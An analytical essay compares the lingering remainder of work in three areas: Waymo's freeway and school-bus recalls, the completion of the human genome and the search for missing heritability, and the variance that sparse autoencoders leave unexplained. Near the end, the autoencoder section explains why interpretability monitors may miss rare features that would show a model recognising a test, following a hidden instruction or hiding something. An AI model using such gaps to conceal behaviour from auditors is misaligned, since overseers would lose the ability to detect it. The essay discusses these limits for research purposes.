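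By then, California's DMV had barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, effective 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes the two incidents behind the decision. Three cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. The California restriction will stay until the company corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

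The Burlingame cars may not be the three cars in the recall filing, because Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates their entry to 5 November, the day before the November update. If they are the same cars and the earlier date is right, the November update did not fail in the way the filing suggests, but the June update still failed to solve the problem.

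Under NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo recalled cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing. The failures began with a software release in August 2025. Waymo's software had long included features to keep its cars from blocking buses. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior, and the software began to treat the cars as blocking the bus. Waymo sent out a fix between 5 and 17 November 2025.

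A week after Waymo finished its fix, NHTSA emailed the company to say that the Austin school district had documented 19 illegal passings of school buses, and to ask whether Waymo had a suitable fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

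School buses and lane closures are common, and the failures repeated within weeks, so these cases don't look much like Koopman's second fleet. They seem to show a problem his example leaves out, which is that fixes can fail and a new release can introduce a failure the old software did not have. Koopman's 2026 essay acknowledges that fixes can fail, citing a school district that tried, without success, to help train Waymo's cars to stop for buses. He speculates that end-to-end learning makes bad behaviour harder to correct.

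Another recall that Waymo filed on 19 November is closer to his idea of a rare combination. A car was following a police officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly obstructed the officer, and there was a collision. But recalls are a poor guide to how heavy the tail is, because a harmless one-time failure is unlikely to lead to a recall.

The freeway cases also weaken any calculation based on miles alone. Twelve of the 13 spring entries happened on two days, five in Phoenix and seven in the Bay Area. Waymo's cars run much the same software, so if one mishandles a closure, the next can too. The 3/*n* rule treats every mile as a separate trial, so a fleet's mileage overstates the evidence when failures cluster like this. There were 13 entries in spring and 11 in autumn, but outsiders can't tell whether the June update reduced the rate without knowing how many freeway miles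 the cars drove in each period.

Reports of these recalls give different sizes for Waymo's fleet, mostly because they refer to different dates and groups of cars. The December 2025 school-bus recall covered 3,067 cars, all capable of driverless operation, and the "nearly 3,000" in the later federal inquiry probably refers to roughly the same group. A May 2026 recall over flooded roads covered 3,791, according to NHTSA. The June freeway recall covered 3,871, but only cars that could drive on freeways without a driver, so the whole fleet may have been larger. The November recalls covered 4,488 cars with fifth- and sixth-generation systems, apparently the entire fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gave 3,871 for November, which is almost certainly the June number.

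### Running a service before the tail is gone

A company doesn't have to eliminate rare failures before it can run a useful service. It can keep its cars away from conditions they handle badly and have people help when a car's software has low confidence in what to do. Waymo does both. While it worked on a fix for flooded roads, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. Its June remedy for construction zones included giving remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered one.

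Restrictions work quickly, but they shrink the service and mostly guard against dangers the company already knows about. Remote assistants can also help with new dangers. Koopman thinks robotaxis need these assistants to be viable, except within very narrow limits, and will for a long time. Karpathy told Patel that there is "more human-in-the-loop than you might expect", though he said he had no inside knowledge of Waymo's system.

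For remote assistance to be safe, Koopman argues, four things have to go right:

- The car has to know when to ask for help. Machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in exactly the situations they were not trained for.
- The assistant has to understand the situation, which may mean reviewing what happened earlier. A car might have passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back.
- The assistant needs enough time and control to solve the problem. Working out what is going on can take tens of seconds, and company policy may not allow anyone to move the car remotely.
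- The assistant's own mistakes have to be rare, because the car often can't catch them. If it asks whether a light is red and gets the wrong answer, it may drive into the junction.

The freeway incidents look like failures of the first condition, because nothing prompts a car to send a query about a construction zone it has not recognised. The third condition is also hard to meet at freeway speed. A car travelling at 60 miles an hour covers a third of a mile in 20 seconds.

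Koopman estimates that companies could easily need another decade to catch enough rare cases for people to accept the remaining risk, if they ever do. That may be too pessimistic, because by Waymo's own calculation its cars already have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, even though the long tail of rare cases remains. Koopman would object that a dangerous event is a safety problem even when nobody gets hurt, and that luck will not keep preventing injuries as the fleet grows.

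Staffing also gets harder as the fleet grows. Waymo's planned fleet of 20,000 cars is more than four times the number in the November recalls. If each car drives as much as now and sends help requests as often, the company will need more than four times as many assistants. It will also need spare staff for events such as a power cut, when hundreds of cars might send requests at once.

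## The human genome: bases read and heritability explained

Geneticists who set out to read the human genome knew roughly from the start how much they had to read, about 3.1 billion bases (the chemical letters of DNA). A self-driving car company, by contrast, can't know in advance how many kinds of rare situation its cars will meet. Even so, a straight-line forecast made midway through the genome project would have been far too pessimistic, putting the finish a century or more away. One made near the end would have been far too optimistic, because it would have predicted a finish in a few months when the last 8 percent took 19 years.

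### Seven more doublings

The Human Genome Project, an international public programme, began in 1990. Its original target date was 2005, according to Strategic Genomics, which kept an unofficial record of its progress. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who forecasts technology by extending exponential trends, cites the project as an example of how people misjudge such trends. Kurzweil (2007) recalled that sceptics were still predicting failure seven and a half years in, when the project had finished 1 percent and would have needed 750 years at that pace. But he argued that the amount of sequence was doubling roughly every year, so seven more doublings would take 1 percent past 100, and "that is exactly what happened".

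The project's records support the general pattern of this story but not its numbers. The halfway point was around spring 1998. That October, *New Goals for the U.S. Human Genome Project* (Collins, Patrinos and colleagues, 1998) reported 180 million finished bases, about 6 percent of the genome, and a capacity of 90 million a year. If the laboratories had never worked faster than that, they must have passed 1 percent by early 1997 and finished at least 4 percent by the halfway point. Russo's *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing* gives a higher figure for 1998, a "disappointing 10 percent", which probably includes unfinished sequence.

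"Finished" meant no more than one error in 10,000 bases. *Assessing the Quality of the DNA Sequence from The Human Genome Project* (Felsenfeld, Peterson and colleagues) gives the finished total for about the start of 1999. The June 2000 figure comes from *Public or private?* (Walgate), the October 2001 figure from *Meeting Highlights* (Wixon, 2001), and the 2003 figure from *Beyond the Human Genome Project* (Taylor, Eizenga and colleagues, 2024).

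| Date | Finished bases | Share of 3.1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| October 1998 | 180 million | 6% |
| Early 1999 | 227 million | 7% |
| June 2000 | about 740 million | 24% |
| October 2001 | 1.75 billion | 56% |
| April 2003 | 2.85 billion | 92% |

From the halfway point to 2003, the finished total doubled about every 14 months on average, close to the 11 to 13 months Kurzweil gives for trends of this kind. But the growth was exponential only at first. From June 2000, the laboratories finished a fairly steady 750 million bases a year, so they completed about two-thirds of the genome at a linear pace. Machines had read most of the genome in draft by then. The remaining work of closing gaps and resolving discrepancies took more human labour.

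The early doublings also depended on investment. The laboratories bought better sequencing machines, and the American National Institutes of Health (NIH) alone spent about $170 million on the project in 1998. At that year's capacity, the rest of the genome would have taken 32 years. Collins and colleagues nevertheless set a deadline of the end of 2003, because they planned to reach 500 million bases a year at half the cost per base. They called the deadline "highly ambitious, even audacious", and met it with months to spare. A forecaster could have got the date about right from the laboratories' purchasing plans, without assuming a general law of exponential progress.

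Kurzweil names none of the sceptics and told the story after the outcome was known, so it is weak evidence for exponential forecasting in general. It does show how wrong a linear forecast can be when a project is still building its capacity. The same equipment could also read most stretches of DNA, so adding equipment sped up progress as long as such stretches remained.

### What "complete" left out

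When the Human Genome Project announced its first draft on 26 June 2000, how complete it was depended on the measure. The laboratories had covered 97 percent of the genome with DNA fragments ready for reading, sequenced 87 percent, and brought 24 percent up to the finished standard.

The 2003 announcement depended on a similar choice of what to count. The project had sequenced 99 percent of the euchromatin, the loosely packed part of the genome where most genes are. That figure excludes the heterochromatin, which is tightly packed and highly repetitive. The sequence covered about 92 percent of all 3.1 billion bases.

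The finished human genome sequence had 341 gaps. *Finishing the finished human chromosome 22 sequence* (Cole, McCann and colleagues, 2008) reports that 308 of these were in euchromatin and added up to only about 28 million bases. The other 33 were in heterochromatin and must have held most of the roughly 250 million missing bases, so closing nine out of ten gaps could still have left most of the missing DNA unread.

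In 1998 the project's leaders wrote that repetitive regions would be hard to copy and assemble, and they asked laboratories to record the size and position of any "irreducible gaps". Some outsiders expected worse. In October 2000 the genomicist David Schwartz estimated that 20 to 30 percent of the genome was difficult to read with the methods of the time (Glausiusz, 2000, *The Emperor's New Genome?*). His estimate was too high, though he was right about the cause.

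At 750 million bases a year, sequencing the missing 250 million would have taken four months. Five years later, Cole and colleagues reported closing eight of the 11 gaps in the original sequence of chromosome 22, using a mixture of methods, and gaining about a million bases. The standard reference genome of 2013, GRCh38, still had 151 million unknown bases, and it had computer-generated stand-ins or errors in other places.

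### Why more short reads would not have filled the gaps

No machine can read a human chromosome from end to end. The project's machines read several hundred bases at a time. Technicians first cut the genome into much longer fragments, grew copies of each in bacteria, and worked out where each belonged on a map. They then broke each fragment into random pieces, read the pieces, and used software to join reads whose ends matched. Taylor and colleagues compare this to a jigsaw puzzle in which repetitive DNA is like blue sky, because a piece may fit equally well in many places.

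Ribosomal DNA, which cells need to build their protein-making machinery, is an extreme case. Its basic unit is 45,000 bases long, and the first complete human sequence has 219 nearly identical copies, arranged in long rows on five chromosomes. A 500-base read from one copy may fit all 219, and collecting ten times as many such reads would not help place them.

Software can place a read from a repeat if the read is long enough to reach unique DNA on both sides, or if it contains enough of the small differences between copies to show which copy it came from. If two copies differ at one base in 500, a 500-base read has a 37 percent chance of containing no differences, while a 20,000-base read contains about 40.

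Long reads must also be accurate. At an error rate of 5 percent, a 20,000-base read has about 1,000 errors, which would hide the 40 real differences. At 0.1 percent, it has about 20. These are also fairly easy to recognise, because most errors vary from one read to the next, whereas a real difference appears in every read from the same copy.

Nurk, Koren and colleagues (2022) explain in *The complete sequence of a human genome* that copying the DNA in bacteria also left repetitive stretches under-represented, so some of them barely reached the sequencing machines. Because the fragments came from several people, the sequences on either side of some gaps came from versions of the chromosome that did not match, and no amount of extra work on those fragments could have joined them.

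### Long reads and an unusual cell line

Adam Phillippy and Karen Miga founded the Telomere-to-Telomere (T2T) Consortium in 2019 to read a human genome from one end of each chromosome to the other. Telomeres are the tips of chromosomes. The group published its sequence in March 2022, after working roughly as follows:

1. It chose a cell line, CHM13, that came from a complete hydatidiform mole, an abnormal growth that usually forms when a fertilised egg loses the mother's DNA and duplicates the father's. Ordinary cells have two different versions of each chromosome. If software finds two slightly different sequences in such cells, they might be two copies of a repeat, or the mother's and father's versions of the same place. The two versions in CHM13 are almost identical, which removes most of this confusion.
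2. It read the DNA with machines from the company PacBio, whose "HiFi" reads are about 20,000 bases long with an error rate of 0.1 percent. The reads covered the genome about 30 times over.
3. Software corrected small errors and joined only reads that overlapped exactly. Many of the errors were miscounts of repeated letters, so the software first shortened every run such as AAAA to a single A. Most chromosomes then came out as nearly a single line, with tangles where repeats allowed more than one path.
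4. For the tangles that remained ambiguous, the group used reads from Oxford Nanopore, which are less accurate but longer than 100,000 bases, and sometimes longer than a million. A read that enters a tangle on one side and leaves it on the other shows which path is right.
5. The group compared the draft with all its data and corrected four large errors and 993 small ones.

Nurk and colleagues estimate that their sequence has about one error per 10 million bases, a thousandth of the rate allowed by the standard for the 2003 sequence. It adds or corrects 238 million bases, the "8 percent" cited in most accounts. Of these, 182 million have no counterpart in the 2013 reference.

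About three-quarters of the 238 million bases are repeats in and around the centromeres, the regions where a dividing cell grips its chromosomes to pull them apart. Another 19 percent are long duplicated segments, and 4 percent are ribosomal DNA. The new sequence includes the short arms of five chromosomes, which were mostly blank in the 2013 reference.

The newly added DNA has 1,956 predicted genes, of which 99 probably code for proteins. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, so the last 8 percent of the bases held only about 0.5 percent of them. The 2003 genome was therefore nearly complete for researchers looking for these genes, but it lacked the centromeres, which matter to those studying how cells divide. The new reference also corrects earlier errors. In a test on 273 medically relevant genes that are hard to analyse, it reduced both false positives and missed variants, according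 to Taylor and colleagues.

Even the 2022 sequence was not quite complete. CHM13 has no Y chromosome, so the consortium added one from another donor a year later. The reads were too short to show the order of the copies in three of the five rows of ribosomal DNA, so the consortium arranged those copies artificially.

Kurzweil (2001) wrote in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that a method gives exponential growth until it "exhausts its potential", and that a new approach then lets the growth continue. The genome project fits the first half of this claim, since bacterial copies and short reads took it to 92 percent and not much further. But the next method was slow to arrive. Researchers made little progress on the gaps for about 16 years, and then the consortium finished in about three. Most of the delay was therefore a wait for better tools, and the project's sequencing record up to 2003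 gave almost no indication of how long that would take.

### Heritability and the part that went missing

Geneticists use a second percentage, the share of inherited variation that known DNA variants explain, because reading a genome doesn't show which of its differences matter.

*Solving the missing heritability problem* (Young, 2019) defines heritability as the fraction of the variation in a trait, within a population, that is due to genetic inheritance. If the heritability of height is 80 percent, genetic differences account for 80 percent of the variance in height among the people in the study, not 80 percent of any one person's height.

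The classic way to estimate heritability is to compare twins. Identical twins share all their DNA, and non-identical twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. Suppose the correlation in height is 0.9 for identical pairs and 0.5 for non-identical pairs. If both kinds of twin have equally similar environments and genetic effects simply add up, the difference of 0.4 is half the heritability, so the heritability is 0.8. If identical twins have more similar environments than non-identical twins, this estimate is too high.

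To find the variants responsible, geneticists run genome-wide association studies, which test about a million common variants, one at a time, for a statistical link with the trait. With this many tests, chance would produce many false links, so geneticists accept a link only if the probability of one at least that strong arising by chance is below 5 in 100 million.

Height was a good trait to start with because it is easy to measure and twin studies put its heritability at about 80 percent. The first three studies together included more than 50,000 people and found 54 places in the genome linked to height. These explained about 5 percent of the variation, which *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data* calls "very discouraging". A 2010 study of more than 180,000 people found 180 places, but together they explained only about 10 percent, according to *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology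 face to face*.

Geneticists called the gap between 10 and 80 percent "missing heritability". *Using Extended Genealogy to Estimate Components of Heritability*, from 2013, lists possible explanations: undiscovered common variants with small effects, rare variants, large structural changes in DNA, interactions between genes or between genes and environment, and heritability estimates that were too high.

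### Thousands of small effects

The first item on that list mattered most. A single variant explains a share of the variance equal to 2*p*(1 − *p*)*β*², where *p* is the variant's frequency and *β* is the effect of one copy, in standard deviations of the trait. A variant with a frequency of 50 percent that adds 0.02 standard deviations to height per copy, or a little over a millimetre, explains 0.02 percent of the variance.

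The smaller a variant's effect, the more people a study needs to detect it. If a variant explains a share *q* of the variance, a study needs about 30/*q* people for an even chance of passing the strict significance threshold. The first 54 places found in the genome explained about 0.09 percent each, which takes about 32,000 people. A variant that explains a thirtieth as much takes about a million.

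In 2010 Jian Yang and colleagues avoided the threshold by estimating the combined effect of all common variants without identifying any of them. They compared people who were not close relatives and tested whether pairs who shared slightly more variants were also slightly more alike in height. They found that common variants account for about 45 percent of the variance in height. According to a workshop summary from NHGRI (2019), the American genome institute, Peter Visscher, one of the researchers, later concluded that most of the heritability was not missing, because the effects were just too small to detect one by one.

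If that was right, larger samples would find the variants, and they did. Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022), in *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, combined data from 281 studies, with 5.4 million participants in total. They also reanalysed earlier studies and subsets of their own data with the same method, so their counts for the earlier studies differ from those originally reported.

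| Largest sample | Variants linked to height | Share of the genome near those variants |
|---|---|---|
| 130,010 | 240 | 0.5% |
| 241,724 | 633 | 1.4% |
| 695,648 | 2,794 | 5.8% |
| 2,502,262 | 7,020 | 13.6% |
| 4,080,687 | 9,863 | 18.4% |
| 5,314,291 | 12,111 | 21.6% |

All the samples except the last consist of people of European ancestry. The 12,111 variants explain about 40 percent of the variance in height among Europeans who were not in the study, close to the most that common variants could explain. Increasing the sample from 2.5 million to about 4 million people yielded 40 percent more variants but raised the variance explained by less than 2.7 percentage points. We would expect such a small gain near the limit, because studies find the variants with larger effects first.

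The undiscovered variants were much like the discovered ones, only weaker, so the old method still worked on them if the sample was large enough. This is the opposite of what happened with the gaps in the genome. But explaining more of the variance took much larger samples. From the first studies to the 2022 one, the sample grew about a hundredfold while the variance explained grew eightfold.

The remainder was also larger than geneticists had forecast. According to an earlier projection, data from about 3 million people would be enough to find 6,000 to 7,000 variants, which would explain more than 90 percent of what common variants can explain. Yengo and colleagues found that it takes around 10,000 variants to explain 80 to 90 percent. They think this is probably mainly because the projection assumed the wrong distribution of effect sizes. If the projections are still right about how traits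 compare, an equally complete map would need about 35 million people for schizophrenia and 50 million for body-mass index.

The same variants explain only about 10 to 20 percent of the variance in height in populations of non-European ancestry, and about 9 percent among people of African ancestry in the UK Biobank, a British research database. Three-quarters of the study's participants were of European ancestry. The underlying causes seem to be largely the same everywhere, but a variant in the study is often only a marker for a nearby cause, and how often the two are inherited together differs between populations. These differences, along with differences in how common the variants are, can account for up to 84 percent of the accuracy lost between European and African ancestries.

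### What whole genomes added

Common variants could never explain all of heritability, and earlier studies had measured rare ones poorly. *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; published online November 2025) used whole genomes from 347,630 people of European ancestry in the UK Biobank to estimate the combined effect of 40 million variants on 34 traits and diseases. It compared the results with heritability estimates from relatives in the same database.

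On average, the variants accounted for 88 percent of the heritability estimated from relatives. Common variants, those with a frequency of at least 1 percent, contributed 68 of those percentage points, and rarer variants contributed 20. For height, the variants explained 71 percent of the variance and the estimate from relatives was 88 percent, so about a fifth of the heritability was still missing. For telomere length, two-thirds of the heritability was missing.

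The estimates behind the average are very uncertain. For one liver enzyme, the variants "explained" 129 percent of the heritability, an impossible figure that reflects the wide margin of error in both estimates. The researchers also chose traits for which rare variants had a detectable effect, so the 20 points may be too high for traits in general.

They could partly test whether the remaining 12 points came from the unread part of the genome, because their data used the 2013 reference. Adding the common variants that only the complete sequence reveals increased the number of common variants by 9.6 percent, but the heritability they explain by only 4.7 percent. If this result holds across traits, it accounts for roughly three of the missing 12 points. The last 8 percent of the bases seems to matter less for inherited differences than its size suggests.

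Some of the missing 12 points may not exist. Relatives share environments as well as DNA, and although Wainschtein and colleagues tried to correct for this, the estimates from relatives could still be too high. *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* argues that family-based estimates include an unknown amount of environmental influence, and that three methods meant to avoid the problem all give an average heritability of about 30 percent. According to *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won*, people on both sides of the heritability debate accept the whole-genome study but disagree about what it shows. If twin studies have overestimated heritability, geneticists spent 15 years trying to close a gap that was partly due to that overestimate.

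### Explaining variance without finding the causes

The 88 percent is an estimate of the heritability explained by all the variants together. The study also searched for individual variants and found 12,129 associations across the 34 traits. On average, these explained 31 percent of the common-variant heritability and 11 percent of the rare-variant heritability. Combining those averages, the study could trace only about 23 percent of heritability to particular places in the genome, compared with 88 percent for all the variants together.

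An associated variant is often not the cause either. People inherit DNA in long blocks, so a variant with no effect on a trait can be inherited with one that affects it. If the two always occur together, they explain the same variance, and explaining more variance cannot show which one is the cause. The 12,111 height variants mark 7,209 regions with an average length of about 90,000 bases, and up to 31 percent of the variants are more than 50,000 bases from any gene. Yengo and colleagues describe identifying the responsible genes and how they work as "a key bottleneck". Researchers who measure variance explained in neural networks face a similar problem.

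Height studies with about 250,000 people explained less of the variance than the study of 5.4 million, but they already pointed to the same broad groups of genes. A biologist who only wanted to know which processes affect growth could therefore have stopped early, but most of the work of identifying the exact variants remains.

Variance explained is an especially poor measure for rare diseases. Suppose one person in 100,000 carries a single copy of a variant that changes height by three standard deviations, or about 20 centimetres. By the formula above, it explains 0.009 percent of the variance, less than half as much as the common variant that adds a millimetre. Geneticists could miss the disease-causing variants in thousands of families, and the total variance explained would hardly change. Wainschtein and colleagues left variants with a frequency below 0.01 percent out of their main analysis,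 and natural selection tends to keep the most harmful variants rarer than that. Geneticists have learned about such variants largely by studying patients and their families. The main catalogue of inherited disorders and traits now lists a genetic basis for nearly 7,000 of them.

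## Interpretability and the variance left unexplained

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network is computing from the numbers inside it. Anyone who runs the network can record all of these numbers, so there are no unread stretches as there were in the genome, but working out what the numbers mean is hard. A popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, which researchers often score by variance explained, much as geneticists score the variants linked to height. In one Google model, an autoencoder with a million dictionary items leaves about 22 percent of the variance unexplained, and a much larger one would probably leave nearly as much.

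### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation. In Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, the list has 3,584 numbers. A single number is often hard to interpret because it seems to respond to several unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the most famous example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores several of them on the same neurons.

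A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. A common version works in three steps:

1. The encoder compares the activation with every item in the dictionary and gives each item a score.
2. It keeps the highest scores, perhaps 60 out of a million, and sets the others to zero.
3. The decoder multiplies each remaining item, which is itself a list of 3,584 numbers, by its score and adds up the results.

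Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary until the sum is as close as possible to the original activation. Researchers then read the passages in which an item is active and try to name what the passages have in common, but the name can be wrong. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) mentions an item that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" got a high score in an automated test, although it is wrong about most uses of the word.

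An autoencoder's width, the number of items in its dictionary, can overstate how many concepts it has found. Anthropic trained an autoencoder with 34 million items, of which only 12 million were in use. Wider autoencoders also tend to split one item into several narrower ones.

### The fraction of variance unexplained

The fraction of variance unexplained is the squared error of the reconstruction divided by the total variation in the original:

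FVU = Σ(*x* − *x̂*)² / Σ(*x* − *x̄*)²

Here *x* is the actual value, *x̂* is the reconstruction and *x̄* is the average. Suppose a neuron has the value 2 on one token and 6 on another, and the autoencoder reconstructs these as 3 and 5. The squared errors add up to 1 + 1 = 2. The average is 4, so the total variation is 4 + 4 = 8. The fraction unexplained is 2/8, or 0.25. A perfect reconstruction would give 0, and one that always equaled the average would give 1.

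Percentages of unexplained variance from different papers are not directly comparable, because researchers combine the thousands of dimensions in an activation in different ways. Suppose one dimension has a variance of 100 and an error of 4, and another has a variance of 1 and an error of 0.5. Dividing the total error by the total variance gives 4.5/101, or about 4 percent unexplained. Averaging the two separate fractions, 4 percent and 50 percent, gives 27 percent. Engels, Smith and Tegmark, whose study of the remainder comes next, average across the dimensions. Gao and colleagues rescale every activation to the same length before they measure the error.

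The score can also improve when the autoencoder has not. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a blog post, describes a case in which variance explained is inflated at larger scales because the variance of the activations changes, while the reconstruction preserves less of the model's behaviour. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder that used one item at a time could reproduce every activation exactly. It would be a lookup table, so its perfect score would not mean that anyone understood the network better.

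### What the remainder consists of

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) studied the part of a model's activations that sparse autoencoders fail to reproduce. Their most detailed results are for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They used existing autoencoders with widths from about 16,000 to 1 million and about 60 features active at a time. They ran the model on 300 passages, skipped the first 200 tokens of each, and collected about 247,000 activations.

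The researchers subtracted each activation's reconstruction from the original to get the error, then looked for the linear formula that best predicted the error from the original activation. If the errors were random noise, no formula could predict them, but this one predicted about half of the error. They call the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error.

As the autoencoders got wider, the linear error shrank and the nonlinear error stayed about the same. A wider autoencoder learns more features, so the researchers inferred that features missing from the dictionary must be in the linear part. To estimate how much of that part would eventually disappear, they fitted a curve to the total, where *W* is the width:

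FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × *W*^(−0.317)

The second term shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows, but the 0.186 stays. They put the nonlinear error at a constant 0.122, which leaves 0.064 of linear error that no increase in width would remove. The curve gives these values:

| Width | Missing features | Lasting linear error | Nonlinear error | Total unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.256 |
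| 1 million | 0.034 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.220 |
| 10 million | 0.016 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.202 |

Each tenfold increase in width roughly halves the share due to missing features. Widening the autoencoder from 100,000 to 1 million items explains another 3.6 percent of the variance, and widening it to 10 million explains another 1.8 percent. All further increases together would add only 1.6 percent. The last row is an extrapolation, since the widest autoencoder in the study had about a million items.

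Each step also takes more computing power than the last. Gao and colleagues found that the amount of text needed to train an autoencoder on GPT-4 grew roughly as the autoencoder's width to the power 0.65. If the computing power per token grows in proportion to the width, an autoencoder ten times wider takes about 45 times as much computing power to train. They also found that larger language models need larger autoencoders to reach the same error, so the task grows with each new generation of models.

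Wider autoencoders also fail on mostly the same tokens as narrower ones. Engels and colleagues predicted a larger autoencoder's error on each token by multiplying a smaller one's error on that token by a single constant. The predictions were good, though less so when the widths were far apart. A passage that is hard to reconstruct with 16,000 items is usually still hard with a million. A researcher interested in such a passage would therefore gain less from a larger autoencoder than the average improvement suggests.

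The missing features are like the undiscovered height variants, because scaling up the same method finds them. The other 0.186 is more like the gaps in the genome. Part of it may come from the autoencoder rather than the network. In an earlier version of the paper, Engels and colleagues suggested that much of the nonlinear error is "introduced error", which the autoencoder creates when it approximates features it has already learned. If so, the autoencoder causes a large part of the 22 percent left at a width of 1 million, and treating all of it as the share of the network still to be explained would overestimate the remaining work.

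They tested this on artificial data whose composition they controlled. As they added noise to the autoencoder's output, their estimate of introduced error rose with it (correlation 0.90). But the method did not work as expected on data made from random vectors, and the nonlinear error was not constant in every layer, so the explanation is plausible but far from settled.

Other results suggest that the nonlinear error will be hard to remove. A new autoencoder trained on the nonlinear error alone left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for one trained on the linear error, and learned items that were harder to interpret. A better method of choosing which items to activate reduced the total error by 3 to 5 percent but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. The nonlinear error also damages the model's predictions, roughly in proportion to its size.

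The floor also depends on how many items may be active at once. In the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4, it is about 0.19 with 60 active items and 0.17 with 256. The 0.19 figure is close to the floor for Gemma, though the two teams measured error differently. Another fit in the same paper, against computing power instead of width, has a floor of only 0.09. All these floors are extrapolations, so treating any of them as a limit on what people can learn about a network would be rash.

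### The same loss measured in computing power

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, also measured how much an autoencoder's errors affect the model's performance. In work first released in 2024, they trained a 16-million-item autoencoder on a late layer of GPT-4, then ran GPT-4 with the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of that layer's real activity. The reconstruction preserved 98.2 percent of the model's performance by one common score, but by another, GPT-4 now predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

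Both figures come from the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. Suppose an intact model has a loss of 2.0, and setting one layer's activity to zero raises it to 13.1. With the reconstruction, the loss is 2.2. The reconstruction has recovered 10.9 of the 11.1 points, or 98.2 percent. But if it takes ten times as much training compute to lower the loss by 0.2, a loss of 2.2 is also what a model with a tenth of the compute would have. (These losses are invented to match the two published figures.)

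The first score is high because its baseline is a model with a whole layer set to zero, which can barely predict anything, so even a poor reconstruction recovers most of the difference. The second score is low because loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small increase in loss is equivalent to a large cut in training compute. In this example, raising the first score from 98.2 to about 99.5 percent would raise the second from a tenth of the original compute to half.

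Variance explained has a similar problem. Its baseline, a reconstruction that always guesses the average, is also very poor. The measure weights each part of the activity by its size, whether or not later layers use it. Suppose 99 percent of the variance is in a component that later layers ignore, and the remaining 1 percent determines the next word. An autoencoder that reproduces only the first component scores 99 percent and ruins the prediction.

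In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of its compute. Bushnaq thought many people outside the field did not realise how large this loss was. Tracing a computation through the network requires autoencoders at several layers, which may make the loss worse.

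Leo Gao basically agreed, and called the score based on zeroed activity "really quite wonky". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the point seemed true, but warned that it is hard to find the right curve for converting loss into compute. Engineers at most companies could not check the 10 percent figure for GPT-4, because that takes a series of smaller models trained in the same way. The figure compares overall prediction quality, so it does not mean that the autoencoder has found a tenth of GPT-4's concepts. Bushnaq noted that an autoencoder could miss half or even 90 percent of the features with only a small increase in loss.

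### Why rare concepts barely affect the score

A feature that is active on a share *p* of tokens, with strength *a*, contributes *p*(1 − *p*)*a*² to the variance. The formula for a genetic variant is nearly the same, and in both cases rare items contribute very little. If 60 equally strong features are active on a typical token, a feature that appears on one token in a million accounts for about 0.0000017 percent of the variance, so an autoencoder could miss it completely with no visible change in its score.

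Many such features could be missing at once. In the curve for Gemma, missing features account for 3.4 percent of the variance at a width of 1 million. On the same assumptions, that 3.4 percent could come from about 2 million features that each appear on one token in a million.

Training favours common features because they reduce the squared error most. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work at Anthropic on features for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, which found that whether an autoencoder learns a feature depends predictably on how often it occurs. A safety researcher may be looking for something rare, such as a sign that the model has recognised a particular test or is following a hidden instruction. Deception is a common theme in text, so the dictionary might well include a general feature for it, but the specific features that show what a model is hiding in one conversation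 are more likely to be missing.

One remedy is to train the autoencoder on a single domain. A feature that appears once per million tokens in general text might appear once per thousand in medical records. It would then contribute about a thousand times more to the variance, and the dictionary would be much more likely to include it. An autoencoder of the same width should therefore explain more of the activity within that domain. But it may work badly on other text, and someone has to choose the right domain. The method therefore suits a hospital that wants to understand a medical model better than an auditor who is looking for hidden behavior and doesn't know which domain it would appear in.

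### Tests on practical tasks

If variance is a poor guide, researchers can instead test whether autoencoders help with a practical task. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those used in training. They compared autoencoders with linear probes, which are weighted sums of the numbers in the raw activation, with weights fitted to labelled examples. The probes did better and took little compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

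A likely reason is that a probe can use the whole activation, including whatever the autoencoder leaves out. If some of the information about harmful intent is in the unexplained variance, a detector built on the dictionary items cannot use it.

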